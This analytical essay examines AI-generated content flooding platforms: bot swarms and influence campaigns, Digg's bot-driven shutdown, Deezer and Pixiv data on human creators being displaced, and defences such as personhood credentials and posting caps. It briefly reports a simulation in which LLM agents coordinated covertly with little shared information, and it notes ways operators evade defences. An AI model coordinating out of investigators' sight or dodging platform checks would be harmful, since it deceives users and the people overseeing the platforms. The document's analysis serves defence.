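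Schroeder and colleagues say that agents can infiltrate vulnerable communities and win followers, and cite the SimSoM paper. But SimSoM doesn't test whether a chatbot could win followers, because the researchers set the number of followers in advance. The model only shows what an operator could do with a large following.

Schroeder and colleagues' main example from before generative AI is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. They use it to illustrate how cost and slow human work limit a campaign, though they don't claim that this fully explains its results. Eady and colleagues found that few people were heavily exposed to it. If labour was the main limit, AI removes it, but cheaper writing helps much less if the main limit was that people had little interest in following or resharing the accounts.

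Publishing more might help even then, because success seems to depend on a few hits. Three of the 49 networks that Meta removed around the 2020 election accounted for most of the people reached. Suppose one post in 10,000 takes off. An operator who publishes 1,000 posts has about a 10% chance of a hit, while one who publishes 100,000 is almost certain to get one. But the odds for each post would probably fall if every other operator, and many ordinary users, also published a hundred times as much, because the audience would have no more attention to give. Platforms might also remove the accounts before any of the posts took off.

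### Simulated campaigns

Nobody has observed a full swarm on a real platform, so researchers have begun to simulate them. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik and colleagues built a social network with 10,000 users played by a language model. They compared runs without a campaign to runs with 1,000 additional AI accounts trying to shift opinion, and repeated the comparison 13 times for each of two campaigns.

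About half of the simulated users had some recorded contact with the campaign's accounts. On a scale from 0 to 10, average opinions moved in the intended direction by 0.13 points on each of two topics in one campaign and by 0.34 points on a single topic in the other. These shifts are small, given that one account in 11 belonged to the campaign. They also depend heavily on the design, in which a language model rated how persuasive each post was and a fixed formula converted that rating into a change of opinion. Olejnik and colleagues stress that the numbers don't estimate real-world persuasion.

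By the end of the simulated single-topic campaign, about 43% of the users' own measured posts were about its topic. The researchers didn't record this figure in the runs without a campaign, so we can't tell how much of that interest the campaign created or how much attention other subjects lost.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), another simulation study, reports that AI accounts given minimal information about each other coordinated nearly as strongly as accounts that discussed strategy together. If real agents behave the same way, investigators may find few commands to trace, though the coordinated posting would still leave a pattern.

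### Digg loses its votes

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, is the case that looks most like a platform overwhelmed by bots. Founded in 2004 and once very popular, it reopened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed again on 14 March, according to TechSpot. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes a letter in which Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and the first bots arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but concluded that it could no longer trust the site's votes and comments.

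Digg had as much trouble with fake engagement as with fake posts. On a young site where 40 votes might put a link on the front page, a few hundred bots could decide what everyone saw without writing anything. The same bots would make little difference on a site where popular posts get 50,000 votes. New platforms may therefore be much more vulnerable than established ones to an attack of the same size.

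How much generative AI contributed is less clear. Mezzell wrote of "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts", but a bot doesn't need a language model to vote. AI could have helped the accounts write believable comments and avoid bans. Digg published no figures for the share of votes or views that came from bots. Many of the spammers may have cared more about ranking in Google's search results than about reaching Digg's readers.

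Bots may not have been the only reason Digg closed. The Daily Dot reported that Digg also said it hadn't found product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people wanted. A site with more loyal users might have had more time to solve its bot problem.

Digg returned in May as a guide to AI news. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* says it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen based on their connections on X. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is at the top of the list. This is close to Schroeder and colleagues' prediction that flooded platforms will fall back on people who are already well known. An unknown person could get a link onto the old Digg if enough users voted for it, but now somebody on the list has to notice it first.

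### 200,000 accounts and 90 posts

A much larger number of bots got far less attention on X. In late August 2026, X announced finding about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres in the United States. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) suggests a substantial influence on public opinion, but X gave no figures for how many people had seen the posts.

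Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who checked X's claim, used an archive that keeps data from accounts X has suspended. He searched it for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had no engagement. X's announcement about the bots, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

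The posts may well have filled the results for that hashtag, but few people would have had reason to search for it. Linvill's 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200, so his conclusion that "no real humans" saw the posts is slightly too strong. X hasn't said what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

OpenAI had already reported the same campaign in June. The operators, posing as Americans, had used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons about electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". The finding that the campaign had little effect is more believable because OpenAI depends on data centres and has an interest in portraying opposition to them as foreign.

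The opposition to new data centres was itself real. TNW cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of respondents opposed them in their area.

AI doesn't seem to have made such campaigns much more popular than earlier ones. DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections, about a month before ChatGPT's release. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

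### Fewer posts, more human accounts

Some political operators appear to have posted less, even though AI may make posting almost free. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russia and pro-China inauthentic accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Their posts fell by half over that period. The number of active accounts fluctuated between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase.

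The accounts behaved more like humans. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. The typical pro-Russia account now uses six languages instead of two, probably with the help of AI translation, and the share of its original posts with images has more than quadrupled. In its contribution to the NATO experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, similarly describes newer bots that blend into conversations instead of posting high volumes of spam.

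Most of this effort has drawn little response. A typical account in the Two Six data got one like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. But each year, about 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, many from real people. This is consistent with the importance of followers in the models. It doesn't show that the accounts gained those followers because of AI, since Two Six Technologies found accounts like these in all three years.

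The fall in posting could partly reflect the limits of the company's detection. The company used machine learning to identify inauthentic accounts and may have missed the most convincing ones. It also excluded accounts set up to push a single story, the kind an operator might use for a short flood.

The study also doesn't cover commercial spam, where operations still combine AI with large numbers of accounts. Meta took action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. X launched a campaign against chatbot spam in July 2026. Meta also found about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan that an operation had mass-produced, probably to sell or use later. Most were dormant, so they took up no space in anyone's feed.

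### A bot that brought people in

Bots can also draw human attention to human posts. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, has an AI bot called CommentRobot that openly comments on users' posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov studied more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024 and looked at the first time the bot commented on someone's post. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

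The extra discussion was often between people rather than with the bot. Relevant comments with social cues worked better than generic ones. The researchers adjusted statistically for the bot's choice of posts and supported their findings with a randomized experiment on 348 active Weibo users.

This is good evidence that automated posts don't always take attention away from people. A bot's comment under a person's post can give others a reason to stop there. But the study compares posts with and without the bot's comments, and doesn't show whether Weibo users commented more in total. If a post that would have had 100 comments gets 123, the extra 23 might come from people who would otherwise have said nothing, or from people who would have commented on somebody else's post.

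Users whose posts CommentRobot helped didn't start posting more often. The bot tended to choose less active users, though active users gained more from its comments. If the extra attention did come from other posts, the bot may have helped already active users at the expense of people whose posts it passed over.

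## Is machine-made content displacing human work?

Crowding out is easier to measure in markets for music, articles and pictures than in political feeds. Generative AI suddenly made new work far more plentiful, but people had no more time to listen, read or look. If volume alone wins attention, AI's share of what people listen to and look at should have risen about as fast as its share of uploads.

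People post much AI-made content under their own names, so it isn't all from bots, and some of it is good. It also doesn't always add to the supply of posts. A consultant who has a chatbot write the two posts a week she used to write herself raises the AI share of posts without taking anyone's place in a feed, but if she starts posting ten a week, other people may lose places.

### Half of new music, at most 3% of plays

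Since January 2025, the music streaming service Deezer has run a program that detects fully AI-generated tracks. The April 2025 figure below comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The rest come from three Deezer releases: a statement about January 2026, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

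| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | not given |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Most plays of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, up to 85% depending on the month, compared with 8% of all plays on the service. If AI tracks got 3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, people listening to AI music accounted for less than one play in 200. That share was probably higher in months with less fraud.

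Fake plays take no attention from human musicians, because nobody is listening, but they can reduce those musicians' royalties. WIPO explains that streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool. If a service divides the pool by plays and 2.5% of all plays are undetected fakes, about 2.5% of the royalties would be paid for fake plays. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from its royalty calculations.

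The gap between uploads and plays doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. Uploads are all new, while plays cover the whole catalogue, so a new track competes with 60 years of older songs. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and gives this as the reason for their small audience. Sound quality may matter less. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), another Deezer release, reports that 97% of people couldn't tell the difference in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one.

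Other services may expose listeners to more AI music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of streaming users, 74% thought they had none.

The 57% includes anyone with even one AI track, so AI music could still be a small share of what newcomers have. If each newcomer had 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, one AI track in every 600 would be enough for about 57% of people to have at least one. False alarms may also raise the figure slightly. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, but up to 5% of collections that size could still contain a falsely flagged track.

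### Half of new articles, a seventh of search results

The gap is smaller for written articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite, a digital marketing agency, analyzed 55,400 English-language pages from a public archive of the web. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, detectors attributed most of the text in 35.9% of new articles to AI. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near half since early 2025.

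*How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the agency Graphite, classified the articles on the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords searched in June 2025. It attributed 14% of these articles to AI, but only 7% of those ranked first. AI articles made up 18% of the articles that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

These percentages may be too high. Graphite found that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Applying the same correction as for a bot detector's errors reduces the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

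As with music, Google's results include work from before ChatGPT existed, so some of the gap reflects the age of articles. Graphite also compared many pairs of pages, one AI and one human, for the same keyword, and the human pages tended to rank higher. This may be because sites that publish a lot of AI text are newer or have fewer links from other sites, which would hurt their ranking even if Google doesn't mark down AI text.

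A search result on the second page may get hardly any visitors. AI articles are rarer near the top, where people click most, so they probably make up a smaller share of what people read than of what the search returns.

The share of web pages that appear to be AI-written depends heavily on whether the count includes old pages. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 web pages it collected in July 2026, but in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Five years earlier, before ChatGPT, about 2% of pages showed such signs, and many of those may have been false alarms. These figures don't measure how many people read the pages.

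### LinkedIn posts that people did see

AI has a much larger share of what appears on LinkedIn. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, offers a browser extension that checks posts as its users scroll, according to PPC Land. Its data therefore describe posts that reached people's screens, which is closer to exposure than a count of everything published. The Decoder gives these shares of fully AI-generated posts, from more than a million posts between April and June 2026:

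| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

The 41% covers only long LinkedIn posts, though reports sometimes give it as a share of all posts. People who install an AI detector may also have unusual feeds.

Most of these posts probably come from real people rather than bots. 404 Media reports that Pangram found people especially willing to let AI speak for them in professional settings, under their real names. Their colleagues and contacts already see what they post, whereas a new bot has to win followers first. How much this displaces other people's writing depends on whether those using AI also post more often, which Pangram's figures don't cover.

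LinkedIn has published only one figure about attention. In August 2026, a few weeks after adding a button for reporting "AI slop", it said that members' views of what it classed as slop had fallen by 40%. It didn't give the number of views, so slop's share of all views could have fallen, for example, from 10% to 6% or from 1% to 0.6%. Neither company's figures show whether people respond less to AI posts than to human ones.

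### What happened to illustrators on Pixiv

Stronger evidence of displacement comes from Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. It has more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI was making about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. Comics were harder to generate because a character has to look the same from panel to panel.

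Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the generator's effect. They followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch, using all their posts from April 2021 to March 2023. They compared the change in illustrators' activity after the launch with the change in comic artists' activity. A holiday or a site-wide drop in visitors should affect both groups and cancel out. The two groups' posting had followed similar trends before the launch.

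Kim and colleagues measured viewers' attention with bookmarks, which people use to save a post to their own collection. Pixiv records the time of every bookmark, so they could see when a post gained or lost attention.

| Outcome | Change compared with comics |
|---|---|
| Bookmarks per illustration each month | −28.5% to −32.4% |
| Posts by all illustrators | −10.1% |
| Posts by commercial illustrators | −14.3% |
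| Posts by other illustrators | −9.4% |
| Posts by the most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Posts by the least productive half | about +7% |

Newcomers made about 90% of the AI content, and fewer than 0.5% of the established creators switched to making mostly AI images. A typical AI-using newcomer posted about 15 illustrations a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator. Based on the study's averages, 23,145 AI-using newcomers posted around 690,000 works over the six months, while 109,495 other new illustrators posted around 560,000.

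Competition from those images seems to be a large part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon and the game Genshin Impact, because AI users had flooded some much more than others. Their fitted line implies about 45% fewer bookmarks per illustration in a franchise where the monthly number of AI posts equalled half the number of all illustrations before the launch, compared with one with no AI posts. General unease about AI should have affected franchises more evenly. The same comparison implies only about 7% fewer posts by illustrators, and that result is statistically weak.

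The 30% loss of bookmarks is estimated from pictures that were already on the site, because the regression compares each post with itself before and after the launch. Posts receive about 46% of their bookmarks in the first month, so a picture from the spring of 2022 had collected much of its total before the generator existed, and it lost 30% only of what would have come later. New pictures by people may have lost more or less than that.

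The loss is also measured relative to comics, which may have gained bookmarks. Comics received only about an eighth of all bookmarks in the data. If viewers tired of AI pictures had moved 5% of illustrations' bookmarks to comics, comics would have gained about a third, and the comparison would have shown illustrations falling by 29%. Nothing in the study suggests a shift that large, but the true loss for illustrators could be well below 30%.

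The 10% fall in posts could be an underestimate, because Kim and colleagues kept each creator in the data only until their last post. An illustrator who gave up in November 2022 is missing from December onwards, rather than being counted as posting nothing. The result therefore shows that illustrators posted less while they were active, but not how many left for good.

Among the illustrators who stayed, those most exposed to AI competition used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI posts favoured and spread their work over slightly more franchises. Kim and colleagues had no access to the pictures themselves, so they couldn't test whether human work got better or more original.

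### Competition and protest

Artists can also post less because they object to AI, even if they haven't lost viewers. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched its own image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art.

Competition for attention could explain both results, but so could artists' anger at one platform and approval of the other. Huang, Fu and Ghose treat the two decisions as signals of where a platform stands on AI, which suggests that they see attitudes as an important part of the explanation. A generator can drive artists away on the day a platform announces it, before any of its output appears there.

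According to Kim and colleagues, photographers on another site uploaded less when their pictures became training data for AI, and Goldberg and Lam also found that people produced less in a marketplace for creative goods. Earlier studies of professional and highly productive creators found that posts fell by 21% to 38%. Kim and colleagues argue that such samples overstate the effect on the average creator, since the most productive illustrators on Pixiv cut back the most. But highly productive creators make so much of the human work that their cutbacks have an outsized effect on its supply.

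### Did audiences gain?

Human artists can lose attention while viewers gain from having more to choose from. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether viewers were better off, but in their data people bookmarked AI illustrations fairly often. In the first three months after upload, AI illustrations by established users averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

Some AI content is very popular. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated video about a jilted ginger cat that had 186.5 million views. The paper also analyses 516 Reddit posts and comments about "AI slop". Complaints about defects were common, but some people enjoyed the content. Because every item in the sample contained the insult "AI slop", the sample can't show how most viewers feel.

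Surveys suggest that enthusiasm for AI music is falling. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Luminate that found interest declined between May and November, while about a third of people were indifferent. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year, and 41% wanted to be able to filter such music out.

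Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, sets out a way for audiences to lose even if AI work is as good as human work. In this model, each creator either makes one work by hand, at a cost, or gets one from an AI tool for free. The tool makes some kinds of content more often than others. If a niche has a share *p* of the audience and a share *q* of the content, its engagement is

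*p*^α × *q*^(1−α)

so total engagement is highest when the content matches what the audience wants.

Suppose half the audience wants portraits and half wants landscapes, but the AI tool makes portraits nine times out of ten. Suppose also that α is 0.5, creators keep all the revenue, and a handmade picture costs half of what it would earn in a balanced market. AI then makes about 82% of the pictures, and landscapes fall from half of the supply to about a quarter. Engagement falls by only about 3%, because some people still find it worth drawing landscapes by hand.

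The model allows one work per creator, so it leaves out the newcomers who post 15 pictures a month. In the model, free AI content can raise engagement if handmade work costs so much that many creators would otherwise make nothing.

### When supply turns into attention

The link between supply and attention depends on how much attention the average AI item gets compared with a human one. If AI makes a share *s* of the items, and each gets *r* times as much attention as a human item, AI's share of attention is

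*s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

| Market | AI share of new items | AI share of attention or visibility | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | 44% | at most 3% of plays | 1/25 |
| Articles in Google's results | about 50% | 14% of results | 1/6 |
| Recent illustrations on Pixiv | 22% | about 19% of bookmarks | 5/6 |

The first two values of *r* are too low to describe how a new AI item does against a new human one, because the middle column includes older human work. The Pixiv estimate is too high, because it assumes that AI pictures by newcomers did as well as those by established users, who already had followers. If newcomers' pictures did half as well, AI's share of bookmarks would be about 11%. Even so, AI pictures on Pixiv drew far more attention relative to their supply than AI tracks did on Deezer.

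How people find content on each platform probably explains much of this difference. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, and Google's ranking puts few AI articles at the top. On Pixiv, sorting by popularity was a paid feature, so many people searching for a character presumably saw the newest pictures first. That order favours people who post a lot, as AI users did.

The age of competing content also matters, because AI-generated songs compete with decades of music that people already love, whereas a LinkedIn feed consists mostly of recent posts. Where people mainly want what is new, a sudden rise in supply can change what they see within weeks. Music would probably change more slowly even if Deezer recommended everything.

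A low *r* protects human work, but AI's share of attention rises steeply once human work is a small part of the supply. At Deezer's *r* of 1/25, AI would need about 96% of the supply to take half of the attention, compared with about 54% on Pixiv. If AI's share of new tracks on Deezer grew from 44% to 90% and nothing else changed, its share of plays would rise from 3% to about 26%. Deezer's reported range stayed at 1–3% through 2026, but AI's share of plays could have tripled within that range, so the rise may already have begun.

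## Which defences work, and what do they cost real users?

Platforms can act against a flood when an account is created, when it posts, while its posts spread, when somebody reads them, or afterwards. They rarely publish how many more human posts people saw after a defence was introduced, so most of the evidence is about accounts and posts.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A phone check for an X account costs about ten cents to pass, and AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. As an alternative, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. It would work like this:

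1. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The check includes an offline step, such as appearing in person, which AI can't fake.
2. When the holder joins a platform, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography showing that they have a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The holder gets a pseudonym that works only on that platform. If they try to sign up again, the platform can tell that somebody has already used the credential there.
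4. Neither the issuer nor other platforms can link the pseudonym to the person, even if they pool their data.

An operator who wanted 500 accounts would then need 500 people. This would limit infiltration, the most harmful tactic in the SimSoM simulations, because nobody can follow 50 inauthentic accounts if the operator has only five.

The obvious way around this is to rent other people's credentials. If 500 people each rented theirs out for $10 a month, the operator would pay $5,000 a month, instead of a one-off payment of about $50 for 500 phone checks. That would put off many spammers but probably not a government, and a government that pays real people to post, as China's did, wouldn't need to rent credentials.

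The privacy protections would make credential rental harder to police. Since nobody can link a holder's pseudonyms, one rented credential could open an account on every platform that accepts it, and a ban on one platform wouldn't alert the others. The limit of one account per person could also hurt real users. Today, someone banned by mistake can usually open another account. With a strict limit, they would be shut out permanently unless an appeal succeeded.

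Adler and colleagues accept that such systems could exclude people, discourage free expression, give issuers and platforms too much power, or fail under attack. They suggest several issuers, so that people can choose between, for example, government documents and biometrics. But if a platform accepted five issuers and couldn't tell when two credentials belonged to the same person, one person could open five accounts.

 

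One system already in use is World ID, from Sam Altman's company World. People get one by letting a device called an Orb scan their irises. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. The total is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a social network that required a World ID today would exclude nearly everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Zoom, Docusign and Tinder support parts of the system, and that Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, thinks some proof of being human may become inevitable.

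A platform could make the check optional and rank verified accounts higher, but people who can't or won't have their eyes scanned would lose exposure. Analysts quoted by Axios are also concerned about World's security and governance. DL News has reported that hustlers gamed the scanning stations by exploiting homeless people, which suggests that buying other people's credentials is feasible. World also offers AgentKit, a tool that lets verified people delegate to AI agents, so proof of personhood may show that a person is behind an account without showing that a person writes its posts.

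### Limits, payments and pauses

Rate limits work best against operators with few accounts. The Syrian botnet's 64 core accounts each posted about 800 tweets a day in their busiest week. A limit of 100 a day would have cut their output by almost 90%, but the operator could have restored it by adding 460 accounts. Phone verification for that many X accounts would cost about $46 at current prices. The same limit would have done little against the bots on Russian election hashtags, which posted less per account than ordinary users did.

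Since 23 February 2026, X has allowed software that posts through its programming interface to reply to someone only if that person has mentioned or quoted the software's account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Readers lose little, because bots can still answer when called. But five months later X found tens of thousands of accounts automating replies, which suggests that operators had other ways to post.

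If platforms charge for posts, fraudsters may be more willing to pay than ordinary people. X has done the opposite and paid some users for posts that do well. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said these payments had been "eviscerating the reply section". According to figures in Tech-ish (2026), users whom X paid were twice as likely to be flagged as spam as unpaid users. This is weak evidence that the payments cause spam, because paid users may also have larger audiences and so more people to flag them. Ending the payments would take income from honest creators and wouldn't affect spammers who earn their money elsewhere.

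Platforms can also add friction, such as a prompt that asks people to consider accuracy before they share. This can improve what people share, but Truong and colleagues cite evidence that flooding makes such prompts less effective. A short pause barely slows a bot. Any benefit comes from its effect on people who would otherwise have shared the bot's posts, and it also delays their good posts.

### Two papers a month

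arXiv, the largest server for research papers that haven't yet been through peer review, offers a recent test of a limit per person. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in all subjects. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

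Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They grew 4.4% that month, compared with an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is a short test, and October's total might have been even higher without the limit.

A cap per person doesn't cap the total because the number of submitters can grow. Suppose 90 researchers submit one paper each and ten submit five each, for a total of 140. A limit of two per person removes 30 papers. The total returns to 140 if 30 new people submit one paper each, or if co-authors of the ten busiest researchers submit the 30 removed papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to use their co-authors in this way, since the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. If everyone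 kept to the limit in October, at least 21,076 people submitted something.

Waiting times and the number of papers per submitter may also be better tests of the limit than total submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. The limit could shorten those waits even while total submissions rise.

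The limit delays some honest researchers. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, points out that a rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit of two. The rule makes sense because moderators have to read rejected papers too, but a researcher whose two submissions are rejected must wait until the next month. arXiv had also tightened entry in January. Gault reports that new authors now need an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. An endorsement is harder to get for someone who knows no one in the field.

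### Capping how far posts travel

A platform could instead limit how many times people can pass a post along a chain, or how many people each sharer can send it to. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) modelled these limits and, according to Truong and colleagues' summary, found that either limit, or both together, can reduce the proportion of distorted messages people receive.

If each retelling of a rumour has a 10% chance of distorting it, 27% of versions are distorted after three retellings and 65% after ten. Stopping the chain after three retellings removes the least reliable versions.

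Truong and colleagues point out that these models assume random distortions, whereas an adversary sends bad material on purpose. An automated post can be false before anyone reshares it, so shortening the chain doesn't make the post more accurate. The cap still reduces its reach, but the operator can write more posts and find more direct followers.

A cap could also reduce the advantage of good posts. In the simplified version of Qiu and colleagues' model, a meme nine times as good as another has an advantage of about 59,000 to one after five links, but only 81 to one after two. If people reshare without regard to quality, as they do in SimSoM, good posts have less of an advantage to lose. In either case, an unknown person whose post would have travelled a long way loses more than a celebrity who can reach a million followers directly.

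X has been testing a "second-degree reply" setting, which lets an author's followers and their followers reply, and blocks other accounts. According to Digital Today, Bier said that no technology could solve spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts and presented the setting as effectively the only countermeasure. If the setting does count anyone who follows the author, a bot could qualify by following the author. A version limited to accounts the author follows, and accounts those people follow, would be harder for bots to get into but would also keep out helpful strangers.

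### Filters for the reader

Filters try to keep unwanted content off the reader's screen without removing it from the platform. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists several that platforms have introduced: Pinterest lets users reduce the amount of AI content in their feeds, TikTok has expanded its labels, and Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight section. These target AI content rather than automated posting, so they can hide work by an artist who uses AI openly and miss a bot that reposts human work.

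Filtering by hand takes a lot of time. One X user described in Tech-ish had blocked 3,047 accounts and muted another 17,665, along with 200 words, and was still getting AI replies. At five seconds per account, the blocking and muting would have taken about 29 hours.

An automatic filter or an AI assistant could screen posts for the reader. Suppose a reader looks at 15 posts in a feed of 45 human and 45 automated ones, and the filter catches 90% of the automated posts but wrongly hides 5% of the human ones.

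| Automated posts sent | Human posts seen without filter | Human posts seen with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 45 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| 450 | 1.4 | 7.3 |

The filter recovers most of the loss from the smaller flood. But an operator who sends ten times as many posts gets nearly the same result as before the reader had a filter. The operator could also test posts against a similar assistant and send only those that pass.

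The 5% of human posts that the filter removes matter even when the reader's feed looks full. Random mistakes would reduce everyone's exposure a little, but if the filter repeatedly mistakes the same people's writing for a bot's, they may lose nearly all of theirs. An assistant also costs money to run, so a flood of bot posts could increase the reader's bill even if it no longer takes up her time.

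### X's 24 hours of updates

In July 2026, Bier spent 24 hours posting live updates on X's campaign against chatbot spam. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects the main figures:

- X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies.
- X's response to a new method now took 12 to 18 hours. Bier said the same problem would have continued for months at Twitter.
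- One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one.

Most of the accounts posted about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. Bier said 99.99% of all spam on X is economically motivated, but didn't explain the calculation.

Forty changes in six months is one every four or five days. If the spammer had made them at regular intervals and X had blocked each new method within 18 hours, the spam would have run for at most about a sixth of the time. But X may have started responding this quickly only recently. Even a 12-hour response is slow for replies under a popular post, because the post may get most of its readers soon after it appears.

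Bier predicted that feeds would improve within six to 12 hours but didn't report whether they did. X counted the accounts it removed but didn't measure which replies people saw or how many human replies regained an audience. One user quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) still saw many automated replies and thought there might be millions more accounts. That is only an impression, but X published no data that could confirm or refute it. Removal counts can be especially misleading when the accounts had little audience, which Stan reported was true of the Chinese bots that X blamed for opposition to data centres.

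X also gave no error rate. One user reported receiving a spam notice by mistake and regaining the account about 12 hours after requesting a review. If 1% of the 42,000 removals were mistakes, 420 people would have lost their accounts, at least temporarily.

arXiv's penalties are harsher but require stronger evidence. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). This protects careful authors who use AI, but a careful spammer can remove the same traces. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

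### Do SimSoM's remedies address infiltration?

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms require accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. This targets flooding, but infiltration alone did more damage in their model. A test triggered only by posting rate would have missed the infiltrating accounts, because they did not post at unusually high rates. It would also challenge some real people who post a lot, including human supersharers, who would pass and continue posting.

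Their other proposals address the problem more directly. They want platforms to find and remove more deceptive accounts, and to warn users who are about to follow an account that posts low-quality content. Platforms could also warn people when an account they follow changes its name, or posts and then deletes large amounts of material. The simulation didn't test any of these remedies.

The earlier feed equation gives a rough comparison for a user who follows 180 real accounts and 50 inauthentic ones, assuming that all accounts post equally often and half of real users' posts are new.

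| Defence | Inauthentic share of the feed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Challenge only accounts with very high posting rates | 36% |
| Make people half as likely to reshare an inauthentic post | 28% |
| Stop people resharing inauthentic posts altogether | 22% |
| Remove half the inauthentic accounts | 22% |
| Remove nine-tenths of the inauthentic accounts | 5% |

Warnings that prevented half the follows would have the same effect as removing half the accounts. Prompts that only discourage resharing can't bring the figure below 22%, because those posts come directly from accounts the user follows.

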